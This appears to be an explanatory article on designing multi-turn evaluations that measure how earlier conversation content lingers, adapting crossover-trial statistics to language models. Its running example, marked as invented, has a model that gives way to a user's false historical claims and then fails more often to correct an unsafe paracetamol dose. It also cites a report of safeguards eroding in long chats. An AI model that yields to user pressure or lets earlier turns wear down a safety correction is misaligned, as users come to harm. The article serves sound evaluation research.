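# Designing multi-turn evaluations that detect lingering effects of earlier conversation content

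## Lingering effects in conversations: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models trained to hold conversations. Their answers depend on earlier exchanges as well as the latest question. A model that has just spent ten exchanges agreeing with a user about history may answer a question about medicine differently from a model with no earlier conversation, even if the question doesn't refer to those exchanges. A lingering effect, or *carryover*, is the influence of earlier content on behaviour measured after that content has ended.

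The term "carryover" comes from medical trials, where a drug given one month can still be acting the next. Detecting carryover in a language model requires a multi-turn evaluation, which is a test where the model answers within a conversation and the evaluator controls what came before.

### How earlier turns reach a later answer

A standard chat model keeps no state between replies. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while people talk to it. When a user sends a fortieth message, the software around the model resends the previous thirty-nine exchanges with the new message at the end, and the model processes all of it to produce the reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, calls the interface "stateless" for this reason, and OpenAI uses the same word for each request to its models.

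A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. The *context* is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply, including any standing instructions and documents. The *history* is the part of the context that comes before the question under test. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory, separate from what the model learned in training. On several Claude models, the context can hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

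Some features look like a second memory but give the model no information beyond its context. A programmer using OpenAI's service can send just the new message and a pointer to the previous response. The server fetches the rest, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input. Providers also store intermediate computations for text that a model has already processed. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 121 million model calls in four Microsoft products and found that this store covered about 80% of the context tokens in one of them, a research agent. This saves a great deal of computing, but the model has the same text in its context either way.

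An earlier turn can affect a later answer only through text still in the context, or through a memory feature that puts some of that text back. It can be hard to tell from the visible transcript what is still in the context. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and by default some Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the context while others drop it. In long conversations, *compaction* may also replace older turns with a summary to save space.

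When an assistant has memory features, opening a new chat window does not guarantee a *fresh context*, meaning a conversation with no history before the test question. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the assistant can draw on past chats, files and connected apps, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the background process that condenses past chats for this purpose. Users can avoid this by choosing an "unpersonalized" temporary chat, though OpenAI may still use limited safety-relevant context there in rare, high-risk situations. An evaluator who needs to know exactly what the model received is better off using the API.

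Statelessness also makes possible experiments that nobody could run on people. According to Anthropic's guide, the earlier assistant turns in a request need not have come from Claude. An evaluator can therefore write or record a *prefilled history*, a set of earlier turns that the model receives as if they were its own conversation. The evaluator can also send the same history many times, or use a *branching design*, in which separate copies of the model receive different histories and then the same test question.

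### The running example

One example will serve throughout. It is an invention, and so are all its numbers.

A user opens a conversation by insisting on several false claims, such as that the Berlin Wall fell in 1979 and that Napoleon won at Waterloo. The model objects at first, but the user keeps pressing, and by turn 10 the model has agreed to all of them. Turns 11 to 39 are about spreadsheets. At turn 40, the user writes that adults can safely take 8 grams of paracetamol a day and asks how to space the tablets. The usual adult maximum is 4 grams a day. The evaluator tests whether the model corrects this error less often than it would without the first 10 turns.

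The ten turns of false history are the *exposure*, the earlier content whose later influence is being tested. The paracetamol question is the *probe*, a test question worded identically in every condition. The evaluator also needs a *control history* for comparison, which matches the exposure in form and length but lacks the content being tested. A first attempt could be ten turns in which the user makes true historical claims and the model agrees. The spreadsheet turns, which are the same in both conditions, are a *washout*, which is anything placed between the exposure and the probe to let the influence fade or to remove it.

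Suppose the evaluator runs each version 100 times, and the model corrects the dose in 90 runs after the control history and in 78 after the exposure. The estimated carryover is a drop of 12 percentage points in the correction rate.

Most of these terms come from the *crossover design*, in which each subject receives several treatments in a randomly assigned order. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the simplest form. Some patients take treatment A and then B, others take B and then A, and each patient serves as their own control. However, A may still be working when B begins. If A is a real drug and B a placebo, patients who took the drug first may still feel better during the placebo period, which makes the placebo look effective. Trialists prefer to prevent this carryover rather than model it. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their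 application in experimental physiology*, a discussion of trials on single patients, recommends eliminating carryover by design where possible, usually with a washout period between treatments whose length depends on factors such as the drug's half-life.

Evaluators of language models want to measure carryover, so they need to rethink many of the methods that trialists developed to remove it before using them. For example, trialists' statistics mostly concern the *carryover gap*, the difference in average carryover between the two orders of treatment, which can be zero even when both treatments have lingering effects. *Counterbalancing* is easier to adapt. It means arranging orders so that each item appears equally often in each position, or after each other item. If the evaluator asks five dose questions in a row, the model's answer to one may influence its answer to the next, and rotating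 the order keeps any one question from always coming last.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports "carryover effects", a borrowed term, in a language model when the question stays the same but what came before it varies.

### Why evaluators care

Most of the field's standard tests put each question in a fresh context. *RankJudge* (2026) cites MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) as examples of these single-turn benchmarks. In the invented example, a fresh-context test might show the model correcting the paracetamol error 94 times in 100. The evaluator would then know how the model performs at turn 1, but would have learned nothing about turn 40.

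Ordinary chats don't often reach turn 40. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 98,007 conversations from two public collections, which averaged 6.9 and 3.3 answer-and-reply pairs per conversation. Agents often run much longer. An agent is a model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a code editor or a search engine, and reading the results. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran two open models on five sets of tasks and found that most configurations averaged between 12 and 62 steps per task. One run reached 786 steps, in a configuration that kept retrying failed file edits. The paper calls these steps turns, but no user speaks between them. Text accumulates as an agent works. In the Microsoft logs, the research agent's median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call. Anything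 that enters the context early, such as a mistaken assumption or a hostile web page, is usually still there much later.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Because OpenAI is describing a failure of its own product, there is little reason to doubt that this happens. OpenAI does not identify the cause, which might be the accumulated length, something particular the user said, or the user's persistence at that moment.

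Published scores are a good reason to test for carryover, but they are weak evidence of how large it is. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) has a single-turn and a multi-turn track. The model that ranked sixth on the single-turn track ranked first on the multi-turn track, and another fell from third to eighth, though the two rankings agreed fairly well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the benchmark sorts its single-turn items by area of risk and its multi-turn items by conversational mechanism, so a model that changes places may just be better at one kind of item. *TurnWise* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it uses a strong model to write the intermediate replies and scores only the final one. Models win fewer comparisons as conversations get longer, but the one-turn scores come from a separate set of questions.

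*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a lingering effect. A user asked for code that used one method of plotting data, and three turns later asked for a different method. With its earlier reply still in the context, the model copied a setting from the old code into the new code, where it was a bug. Without that reply, the model wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify user messages from real conversations, and found that 36.4% of those after the first were self-contained. A self-contained question in the middle of a conversation, like the one about paracetamol, is therefore not unusual.

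Influence from earlier turns can be useful. When Huang and colleagues deleted the whole history, the quality of replies dropped substantially. Safety sometimes depends on the history too. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but mean something else after earlier signs of distress. A model that ignored the history would fail in these cases. The company reported that safe responses in such long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The running example avoids the need to tell useful influence from harmful influence by using a probe whose right answer does not depend on the history. Eight grams of paracetamol is too much whether or not the user is wrong about Napoleon.

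### Three things that look like carryover

The first mistake an evaluator can make is to attribute a *loss of ability in long contexts* to the exposure. Anthropic's documentation says that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. In the example, the model corrects the dose 94 times in 100 in a fresh context, 90 times after the control history, and 78 times after the false history. Four points of the 16-point drop would occur after any conversation of that length and form, so only the other 12 can be attributed to the false claims.

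How much a longer input hurts performance depends on what fills it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced irrelevant text with blank space, and two small open models still did worse as the input grew, even with the needed evidence in the most favourable positions. Two larger commercial models kept perfect scores at every length on one of the tasks. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared kinds of filler. On MMLU, a small model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. In a retrieval task, 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text did not lower the score, but hiding the same text from the model while keeping its positions lowered it by 46 points. These figures come from small models and may not hold for the largest ones. Still, it seems fairly clear that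 padding a fresh context with blanks to the right length does not make a control history, because the padding has its own effect, which may be bigger than the one under study.

*Ordinary variation between runs* can also look like carryover. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same context can produce a correction on one run and none on the next. Suppose the false history has no effect, the model corrects the dose 90% of the time in both conditions, and the evaluator runs each condition 20 times. The two scores will still differ by 10 points or more in about 42% of such studies. A single striking transcript is even weaker evidence of carryover. Small studies can also miss a real effect, so the absence of a visible gap in 20 runs is poor evidence that there is none. To claim that a history makes no practical difference, an evaluator has to fix an *equivalence margin*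 in advance, which is the largest effect small enough to ignore, and then collect enough runs to rule out anything larger.

A model may also be responding to *a user who is still pressing at the moment of measurement*. Suppose the message at turn 40 reads: "You've admitted I was right about everything so far, so don't argue about this either. How do I space 8 grams?" If the model gives way, it may be yielding to that message, and it might have done the same at turn 1. Such pressure is common in real transcripts. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 user replies to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, and 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer. An evaluator who selects long, argumentative conversations and scores the final reply will often be scoring a response to current pressure.

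Fixing the wording of the probe controls the last message but not the turns between exposure and probe. If a person or a second language model plays the user freely, that user may become pushier once the model has started to agree, so the user's messages differ between the two conditions before the probe arrives. A *replay* prevents this by running a recorded conversation again with the same user messages, with or without an edit to the history. However, replays give a narrower result. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which uses them, states that its effects exclude anything that works through the user's later reactions, which do occur outside the laboratory.

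## What crossover trials teach about carryover

Trialists learned most of what they know about carryover from arguments over the smallest crossover design, the AB/BA trial, named after its two treatment orders. Researchers measure the outcome once in each treatment period.

The crossover design is attractive because patients differ so much from one another. In a parallel trial, where each patient takes only one treatment, a few unusually ill people in one group can hide a modest drug effect. In a crossover, each patient is their own control, so stable differences between patients cancel out. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2024) shows that, with no carryover and equally variable scores, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many patients as a parallel trial, where ρ is the correlation between a patient's scores in the two periods. If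 ρ is 0.7, a crossover needs 30 patients where a parallel trial needs 200.

That saving depends on an assumption about carryover, and a little algebra shows which one.

### The algebra of an AB/BA trial

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, describe the trial with a model that needs only a few symbols. Say A is a drug, B is a placebo, and the outcome is a relief score where higher is better. Let t be the average effect of the drug compared with the placebo. Let p1 and p2 be the average placebo scores in the two periods if nothing had come before. They can differ, because patients get better or worse with time. Finally, let cA be the average amount that having taken A first adds to the second-period score, and let cB be the same for B. The four group averages are then:

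| Order | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | p1 + t | p2 + cA |
| B then A | p1 | p2 + t + cB |

The carryover gap, d, is cB − cA. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (Koner, 2024) defines it as cA − cB, so anyone comparing papers should check the sign.

In each period, the researcher subtracts the average of the group now on B from the average of the group now on A:

- Period 1: (p1 + t) − p1 = t
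- Period 2: (p2 + t + cB) − (p2 + cA) = t + d
- Average of the two: t + d/2

The last line is the pooled estimate that crossover trials normally report. The period averages p1 and p2 cancel, which is why trialists use both orders, but half the carryover gap remains in the estimate.

Suppose the drug's true effect is t = 0.20 and the baselines for the two periods are p1 = 0.50 and p2 = 0.55. Suppose also that the first-period treatment still adds 0.12 in the second period if it was the drug and 0.02 if it was the placebo, so that d = 0.02 − 0.12 = −0.10. Patients who start on the drug average 0.70 and then 0.67, while those who start on the placebo average 0.50 and then 0.77. The difference between drug and placebo is 0.20 in the first period and 0.10 in the second, so the pooled estimate is 0.15, a quarter below the true effect. Recruiting more patients would make the estimate more precise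 but would not remove this bias.

If the placebo's carryover also rises to 0.12, the last average becomes 0.87, and both contrasts and the pooled estimate equal 0.20. The bias disappears even though there is more carryover than before, because pooling requires *equal* average carryover in the two orders, whether or not it is zero. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, a page from an online statistics course, illustrates unequal carryover with two educational tests, one of which teaches people more than the other. People who take the more instructive test first have an advantage on the second.

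By the same algebra, carryover that is equal for both treatments can't be detected from the trial's averages, even if it is large and present in every patient. If both treatments add 0.12 to whatever follows them, the averages are the same as if p2 were 0.12 higher and there were no carryover.

Counterbalancing the order of conditions cancels practice and fatigue effects when they affect both orders alike, but it cancels carryover only when the carryover is symmetric. Ho and Min (2025) point out in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that researchers usually cannot verify this symmetry in advance.

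### Testing for carryover first

In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed checking crossover trial data for carryover before deciding how to analyse them. This became known as the two-stage procedure.

The first stage adds up each patient's two scores. Every patient has taken both treatments and been through both periods, so the two groups' average totals should match unless the order made a difference. In the model, the total for B-then-A minus the total for A-then-B is d. If the totals differ significantly, the researcher discards the second period and analyses the first as a small parallel trial, since nothing can have carried over into it. Otherwise, the researcher pools both periods. Because the test was known to be weak, Grizzle recommended a 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%.

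A made-up trial of ten patients in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* illustrates how weak the test for carryover can be. The patients who took A first averaged 30.6 and then 21.0, and those who took B first averaged 22.2 and then 30.0. The difference between A and B was therefore 8.4 in the first period and 9.0 in the second, which gives a pooled effect of 8.7 and an estimated gap of 0.6. The gap's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, works out at 1.9, almost three times the 0.67 that the paper gives for the pooled effect. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3.8 to 5.0. The test would find no significant carryover, even though the data are compatible with a gap more than half the size of the treatment effect.

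The totals are imprecise because the carryover test compares different people, so it includes all the variation between patients that the crossover was meant to remove. If scores are equally variable in both periods, the standard error of the difference in totals is √(2(1 + ρ)) times that of the first-period contrast, where ρ is the correlation between a patient's scores in the two periods. A high ρ makes a crossover worth running but also makes its carryover test less precise.

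The procedure's low power makes it unhelpful, and in 1989 the statistician Peter Freeman showed that it was also harmful, because it raised the rate of false positives above the nominal level even when there was no carryover. Senn recalls in *Testing Times* that the drug company he joined in 1987 had a program that ran all the steps automatically and returned a single p-value. He disliked it from the start, but worked out what was wrong only when a colleague presented a trial in which the carryover test and the first-period test were both significant.

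Senn illustrates the fault with a simulation of 1,000 trials, each with 24 patients, 12 in each order. He set the treatment effect and the carryover to zero, and the correlation between periods to 0.7. At the 5% level, about 50 of the trials should show a treatment effect by chance. The pooled analysis, applied to every trial, gave 50 false positives, and the first-period analysis gave 53. The two-stage procedure, which only chooses between these two analyses, gave 91.

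The excess false positives came from the trials that failed the carryover test. There were 99 of these, about as many as expected at a 10% threshold, and in 48 of them the first-period data then showed a significant treatment effect although none existed. The other 901 trials produced 43 false positives, or close to 5%.

The two tests go wrong together because they share data. A patient's total includes the first-period score, so a group that scores high in the first period by luck tends to have high totals too. With equal variances, the correlation between the two comparisons is √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between a patient's two scores. This gives 0.92 when ρ is 0.7, which matches what Senn observed, and 0.71 even when ρ is 0.

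Replying to a reader's comment, he explained it in terms of unlucky randomisation. If by chance one group contains more patients who will do badly on any treatment, that group's totals will be low, and the carryover test may well be significant. The pooled analysis would have been safe, because it compares each patient's own results under the two treatments. The first-period analysis compares the two unequal groups directly. So the procedure tends to move researchers to the first-period analysis in the trials where it will mislead them.

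Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complained that he still came across this procedure more than thirty years after Freeman's paper. One example is *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, which tested a dementia drug. The researchers analysed different outcomes from the same patients in different ways, depending on the carryover test. The test was significant for a simple calculation task, so they used only the first period for that task. It was not significant for a number-location task or a letter-cancellation task, so they used the standard crossover analysis for those.

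### What to do about an unknown gap

Freeman assumed normally distributed scores and equal groups. Liu and Zhang drop those assumptions and reach a similar conclusion for survey experiments, where political scientists have recently started using crossovers to save money. In their main example, 453 respondents rated their support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" in random order, on a three-point scale. Pooling both answers gave a standard error of 0.033, compared with 0.070 for the first answers alone. Without the second question, the researchers would have needed more than four times as many people to get the same precision.

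The carryover test in this experiment was not significant, and it remained so after Liu and Zhang created a carryover effect by subtracting 0.20 from the second answer of everyone in one of the two orders. They calculate that a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20 points, but that the carryover gap must reach 0.34 points for the test to have the same chance of detecting it. They show that carryover is harder to detect than the treatment effect whenever people's two answers correlate positively and the gap is no larger than the treatment effect, which are both usually safe assumptions in survey research. Researchers can therefore learn little about the gap from a non-significant result in a small study. If a study is large enough for the test to be trustworthy, the first period alone would have been enough to detect the treatment effect, so pooling the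 two periods was unnecessary.

The two-stage procedure also makes confidence intervals unreliable. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With the welfare experiment's parameters, the procedure's interval contains it 92.4% of the time when the gap is zero, and as little as 43.3% of the time when the gap is 0.19 points. A larger sample can reduce this coverage further. In a simulation based on another survey experiment, coverage fell to about 37% as the sample grew, then recovered once the sample was large enough for the test to reject pooling almost every time. Always pooling doesn't solve the problem. If the gap isn't zero, the interval narrows around t + d/2, and in a large enough study it will almost never contain t.

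Liu and Zhang recommend dropping the test and reporting a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how large the gap would have to be to overturn the result. Let z be the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. If the result is significant at the 5% level, the smallest gap that would make it non-significant is 2(1 − 1.96/|z|) times the pooled estimate. In the drug example, suppose the pooled estimate of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.03. Then z is 5, the multiple is 1.22, and the gap would have to be about +0.18. A positive gap means that the placebo leaves a bigger lingering benefit than the drug does, which is hard to believe. The true gap in the example, −0.10, has the opposite sign and makes the drug look weaker than it is. A researcher could therefore be fairly confident that the drug works, but much less confident about the size of its effect.

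To find out what sizes are realistic, they collected 25 significant comparisons from eight papers. The estimated gap averaged 35% of the pooled effect, ignoring its sign, while the gap needed to overturn significance averaged 117%. One study with only 24 people had an average gap larger than the one needed to overturn its results, but in the direction that shrinks effects. The gap estimates are as noisy as the test itself, and noise inflates their average size, so the true gaps may well be smaller. All of this comes from people answering surveys, so it doesn't show how large the gaps would be in a language model.

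### The case for crossovers

Trialists kept using the crossover design despite these problems. Andrew Willan and Joseph Pater, in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986), asked how much carryover would make a parallel trial the better choice, and concluded that in many situations the amount is substantial and unlikely to occur. According to Koner's account of their condition, a crossover with equal numbers of patients has more power as long as the carryover gap, relative to the treatment effect, is smaller than 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.7 this limit is about 1.2, so the drug would have to leave behind more than its full effect before the crossover lost its advantage.

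The bias is also often conservative. If an effective drug is still working during the placebo period, the pooled estimate is too small, and Shi and Ye show that this kind of carryover does not inflate false positives in a one-sided test. The trial loses some power, but the loss is often acceptable. If the carryover goes the other way, the pooled estimate is too large and false positives increase.

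Senn still considers crossover trials very useful on occasion, provided that the expectation of little carryover is based on biology and pharmacology. A drug for asthma or migraine that leaves the blood within a day is a good candidate, but a treatment that cures the patient is not, since it leaves nothing to treat in the second period.

Some carryover comes from habit rather than pharmacology. Shi and Ye discuss an HIV-prevention trial in which girls and young women used a monthly vaginal ring in one period and daily pills in the other. Someone used to a month of effortless protection may find daily pills a burden and skip them. A washout may not remove that habit, and in this trial it would also have left participants at risk without protection. A model that has given way to a user for ten turns is more like these participants than like a patient with traces of a drug in the blood. There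 is no known half-life for this influence, so evaluators can't assume it has gone by turn 40, especially when the text that caused it is still in the context.

### Changing only the past

For an evaluator who wants to measure carryover and not t, the AB/BA trial is a poor instrument, even with unlimited data.

To see why, suppose we run the example as an AB/BA trial, where A is the ten turns of false history, B is the control history, and the dose question follows each. Half the conversations start with A and half with B. In the first period, the model corrects the dose in 75% of conversations after the false history and 90% after the control history, a difference of −15 points. In the second period, with the histories swapped, the rates are 75% after the false history and 78% after the control history, a difference of −3 points. The two differences are 12 points apart. That gap correctly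 measures the carryover from the false history if the control history has no lingering effect, since the earlier false claims lowered the score after the control history from 90% to 78%.

Now suppose that the model is slightly harder to sway later in a conversation, so that the last figure is 81%. The second contrast becomes +3 and the gap becomes 18, although the lingering effect of the false history has not changed. Four averages are too few to distinguish carryover from a treatment effect that varies between periods. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2025) proves that if the only assumption is that later treatments cannot affect earlier outcomes, no weighted combination of group averages gives an unbiased estimate of carryover in the AB/BA trial.

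What is missing is a group that stays on the same treatment. In 1968 Leslie Balaam proposed a design with four sequences, AA, BB, AB and BA, to which researchers assign patients at random. With the drug example's original numbers, and assuming that what a treatment leaves behind does not depend on what follows it, the second-period averages are:

| Taken first | Now on A | Now on B |
|---|---|---|
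| A | 0.87 (AA) | 0.67 (AB) |
| B | 0.77 (BA) | 0.57 (BB) |

Groups AB and BB both take the placebo in the second period and differ only in what they took in the first. The second-period difference between them, 0.67 − 0.57 = 0.10, is the carryover of the drug relative to the placebo among people now taking the placebo. Comparing AA with BA gives the carryover among people now taking the drug. Jiang and Ding show that both comparisons are unbiased without assuming that carryover is symmetric or that treatment effects stay constant.

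The table also shows what went wrong with the smaller design. Its second-period contrast is BA − AB, and by simple rearrangement:

BA − AB = (AA − BB) − (AB − BB) − (AA − BA)

The first bracket is the effect of taking the drug throughout rather than the placebo, which is 0.30 here. The other two are the carryover onto the placebo and the carryover onto the drug, each 0.10. An AB/BA trial yields only the combined result, 0.10, so its data cannot separate the three terms.

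In real trials the two carryover effects may differ. Koner notes that a drug's lingering effect can depend on whether the patient next takes the same drug or a different one. The same may be true of a conversation. Comparing AB with BB tests whether earlier false claims affect how the model behaves once the conversation has moved on. Comparing AA with BA tests whether a model that has given way once gives way more readily when the user starts pressing again. An evaluator might care about both effects, but should not average them and report the result as carryover.

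The paracetamol test needs only the AB and BB arms, with the spreadsheet turns and the dose question as the second period. That period must be identical in both arms, but it doesn't have to repeat the control history. The correction rates of 78% and 90% in the running example come from this comparison, so the branching design amounts to two of Balaam's four arms. The design extends directly to longer conversations. Jiang and Ding define carryover across any number of periods by comparing two sequences that differ only at one earlier period.

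In medicine, this comparison requires many patients because it is made between different people, which loses the crossover's advantage of comparing each patient with themselves. With equal variances, estimating the difference between AB and BB takes 2/(1 − ρ) times as many patients per group as estimating a treatment effect of the same size by pooling the two groups of an AB/BA trial. When ρ is 0.7, that is nearly seven times as many. This may be partly why trialists rarely use Balaam's design. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* reviewed 73 two-treatment glaucoma trials, of which 72 were AB/BA.

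Most of this expense is unnecessary when testing a language model, because copies of the same model have the same weights and so don't differ in the way that patients do. Runs still vary with random word choice and the details of each test scenario, but the evaluator can run every scenario with both conversation histories, in separate conversations that can't affect each other. This removes the main reason to use a crossover and accept its assumptions.

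In the AB/BA version above, the model answers the dose question twice. Ho and Min point out that a first-period outcome can alter the participant's state and so influence the second outcome. This problem is worse for models than for patients because the model's first answer stays in the context. If the model corrected the dose at the end of period 1, it can repeat that correction in period 2, whatever the history in between. The branching design avoids this problem because the evaluator asks the question only once, at the end.

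Ho and Min define carryover by comparison with a person who enters the second period with no earlier exposure, and they note that nobody observes such a person in a counterbalanced study. With a language model, the evaluator can observe the equivalent by asking the dose question in a fresh context.

The AB/BA algebra still applies when evaluators are not studying carryover and want to avoid it. Suppose someone compares two ways of wording a safety question by putting both in one conversation, rotates the order, and averages the results. The reported difference is t + d/2, even if a test for order effects is non-significant. An evaluator who wants t can get it by asking each version in its own fresh context. This requires only a few more model calls, whereas a trialist would need a second group of patients.

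## Stating the effect and choosing the comparison

An evaluator who asks whether an earlier conversation affects a later answer has to state what that conversation is being compared with. In the running example, the model corrects the paracetamol dose 78 times in 100 after the false history. The evaluator could compare that rate with the rate in a fresh context or after another conversation of the same length, but these comparisons measure different effects. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, discuss experiments in which people talk to chatbots and advise researchers to decide which effect they want to measure before designing the study. Applied to a carryover test, this advice means choosing the comparison before writing any prompts.

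### Three contrasts

Let Y(h, g, q) be the outcome when the model receives an opening history h, then a gap g, then the probe q. In the example, Y is 1 if the reply corrects the dose and 0 if it doesn't. The opening history is either the exposure, e, or the control history, c. The gap is the 29 spreadsheet turns, and the probe is the dose question. A fresh context has no opening history and no gap, so its outcome is Y(0, 0, q). E[Y] is the average of Y over many runs, which here is the correction rate.

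| Contrast | Definition | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(e, g, q)] − E[Y(0, 0, q)] | 78 − 94 = −16 points |
| Presence effect | E[Y(c, g, q)] − E[Y(0, 0, q)] | 90 − 94 = −4 points |
| Content effect | E[Y(e, g, q)] − E[Y(c, g, q)] | 78 − 90 = −12 points |

The total effect is the sum of the other two, because the rate after the control history cancels out when they are added. The total effect is useful for judging whether fresh-context scores are a good guide to long conversations. The content effect is the one to report as carryover from the false claims.

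The presence and content effects can also cancel out. Suppose another model corrects the dose 84 times in 100 in a fresh context, 92 times after the control history and 84 times after the false history. The total effect is zero, but the false claims still lower the correction rate by 8 percentage points. An evaluator who compared the false history only with a fresh context would miss that drop.

The presence and content effects add up to the total effect when they are expressed in percentage points, but not when they are expressed as relative changes. In the running example, the relative drops are 4.3% for presence and 13.3% for content, which add up to 17.6%, while the total relative drop is 17.0%.

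The presence effect combines the effects of the control history and the gap. If it is large, the evaluator can split it by adding a condition with only the spreadsheet turns, Y(0, g, q). If the model corrects the dose 91 times in 100 in that condition, the spreadsheet turns account for 3 of the 4 points and the control history for 1.

### How the comparison changes the answer

Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, studied what happens when a conversation switches from one task to another, such as from text questions to questions about images. Earlier researchers compared scores after a switch with scores without any history, which gives a total effect. Kawarada and colleagues instead used a baseline whose history contained examples of the task being tested, so both conditions included a conversation. With three earlier examples, switching from text to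 images lowered GPT-4.1-mini's scores by an average of 30%, while switching from images to text lowered them by 3%.

However, a same-task history also helps the model, because it contains worked examples with correct answers. Suppose a model scores 60 with no history, 57 after an unrelated task and 75 after examples of the same task. The unrelated task lowers the score by 5% compared with no history, but by 24% compared with the same-task history. Most of that 24% comes from the lack of helpful examples, not from harm done by the unrelated task. In the study, GPT-4.1-mini's drop on switching from text to images grew from 19% with one example to 35% with five. This could mean that more unrelated examples do more harm, or that more same-task examples give more help.

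The size of an effect can also depend on how researchers remove the history. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) describes a system that uses a user's past articles to help categorise news articles. The user's own history raised accuracy by 2.3 points compared with a model trained without any history. When the researchers instead compared against a model trained with histories but tested without them, the gain appeared to be 4.8 points. Part of the larger figure presumably comes from removing an input the model had learned to rely on.

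They also examined the common practice of swapping in a random user's history, which changes the topics as well as the person. Category labels alone reproduced 86% of the accuracy gap between a user's own history and a random user's. A carryover test has the same problem if the exposure text is about historical events and the control text is about cooking. Comparing the two gives a valid estimate of the effect of replacing one text with the other, but the evaluator can't attribute that effect to the false claims.

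### Writing the question down

For the running example, the full question might be: "How much less often does the model correct an 8-gram paracetamol dose after ten turns in which it comes to agree with false historical claims, followed by 29 turns about spreadsheets, than after ten turns of true claims and the same spreadsheet turns?"

The evaluator must also say whether the exposure is a fixed text or a way of behaving. Fresh and Shin separate the effect of a particular conversation from the effect of a *policy*, the rules that generate one side of it. They imagine a study that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist assigned to the uncivil chatbot calms it down and has a fairly civil conversation, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Comparing everyone in the two groups gives the effect of the assignment, which isn't the effect of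 having an uncivil conversation.

If the evaluator has a second language model play a pushy user, the tested model will give way in some runs and hold out in others, so the average over all runs measures the effect of being pressed. Keeping only the runs in which it gave way doesn't isolate the effect of giving way, because those runs may come disproportionately from scenarios where its confidence was already low. A prefilled history avoids this selection by fixing the text in advance.

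Evaluators face a similar choice about whether to fix the text of the gap. If the model writes new replies to the spreadsheet questions in every run, the false history may change those replies, which may then change the answer about the dose. Fixed text prevents this indirect effect. An evaluator who wants to predict what happens in real use may prefer new replies, but should report that choice because the two versions can give different results.

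### When the history should matter

A content effect can be appropriate. Suppose the user says at turn 3 that the tablets are for a nine-year-old, and asks at turn 40 how many to give. The model should use the stated age, because the 4-gram limit applies to adults. A finished argument about Napoleon should not affect the answer. Before running the test, the evaluator should write down the correct answer for every pair of history and probe. If the correct answer is the same after both histories, a change in accuracy is improper carryover. If the correct answers differ, a model that gives the same answer both times has failed to use relevant information.

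In *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, Song, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements on two models that take recorded speech as input. In one example, the recordings state that a person's suitcase is green and their backpack is white. The researchers then changed only the backpack's color, to yellow. This should change the answer to a question about the backpack but not the answer to one about the suitcase. On questions about the changed detail, one model answered both versions correctly in 77% of pairs and the other in 93%. On questions about the unchanged detail, they chose the answer belonging to the other recording 15% and 5% of the time.

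Some of those wrong choices may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match that option. Song and colleagues measured a content effect, in the sense used here, in a separate experiment. They kept the number of recordings fixed and replaced two neutral ones with two that each named a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in one model and 8.6 in the other. These are fairly small speech models, so the numbers may not apply to the best chat models, but the paired questions would work for any model.

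Using both kinds of probe also catches a model that ignores its whole history. Such a model would show no content effect on the paracetamol question and would look ideal there, but it would fail the question about the nine-year-old.

Two benchmarks for assistants that remember their users offer ways to label such cases. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant brings up personal details when the question doesn't call for them. Some of its questions are unrelated to the user's known interests, while others are "baiting" questions, which only look related. For the user in the running example, a baiting question might be about the opening hours of a Napoleon museum.

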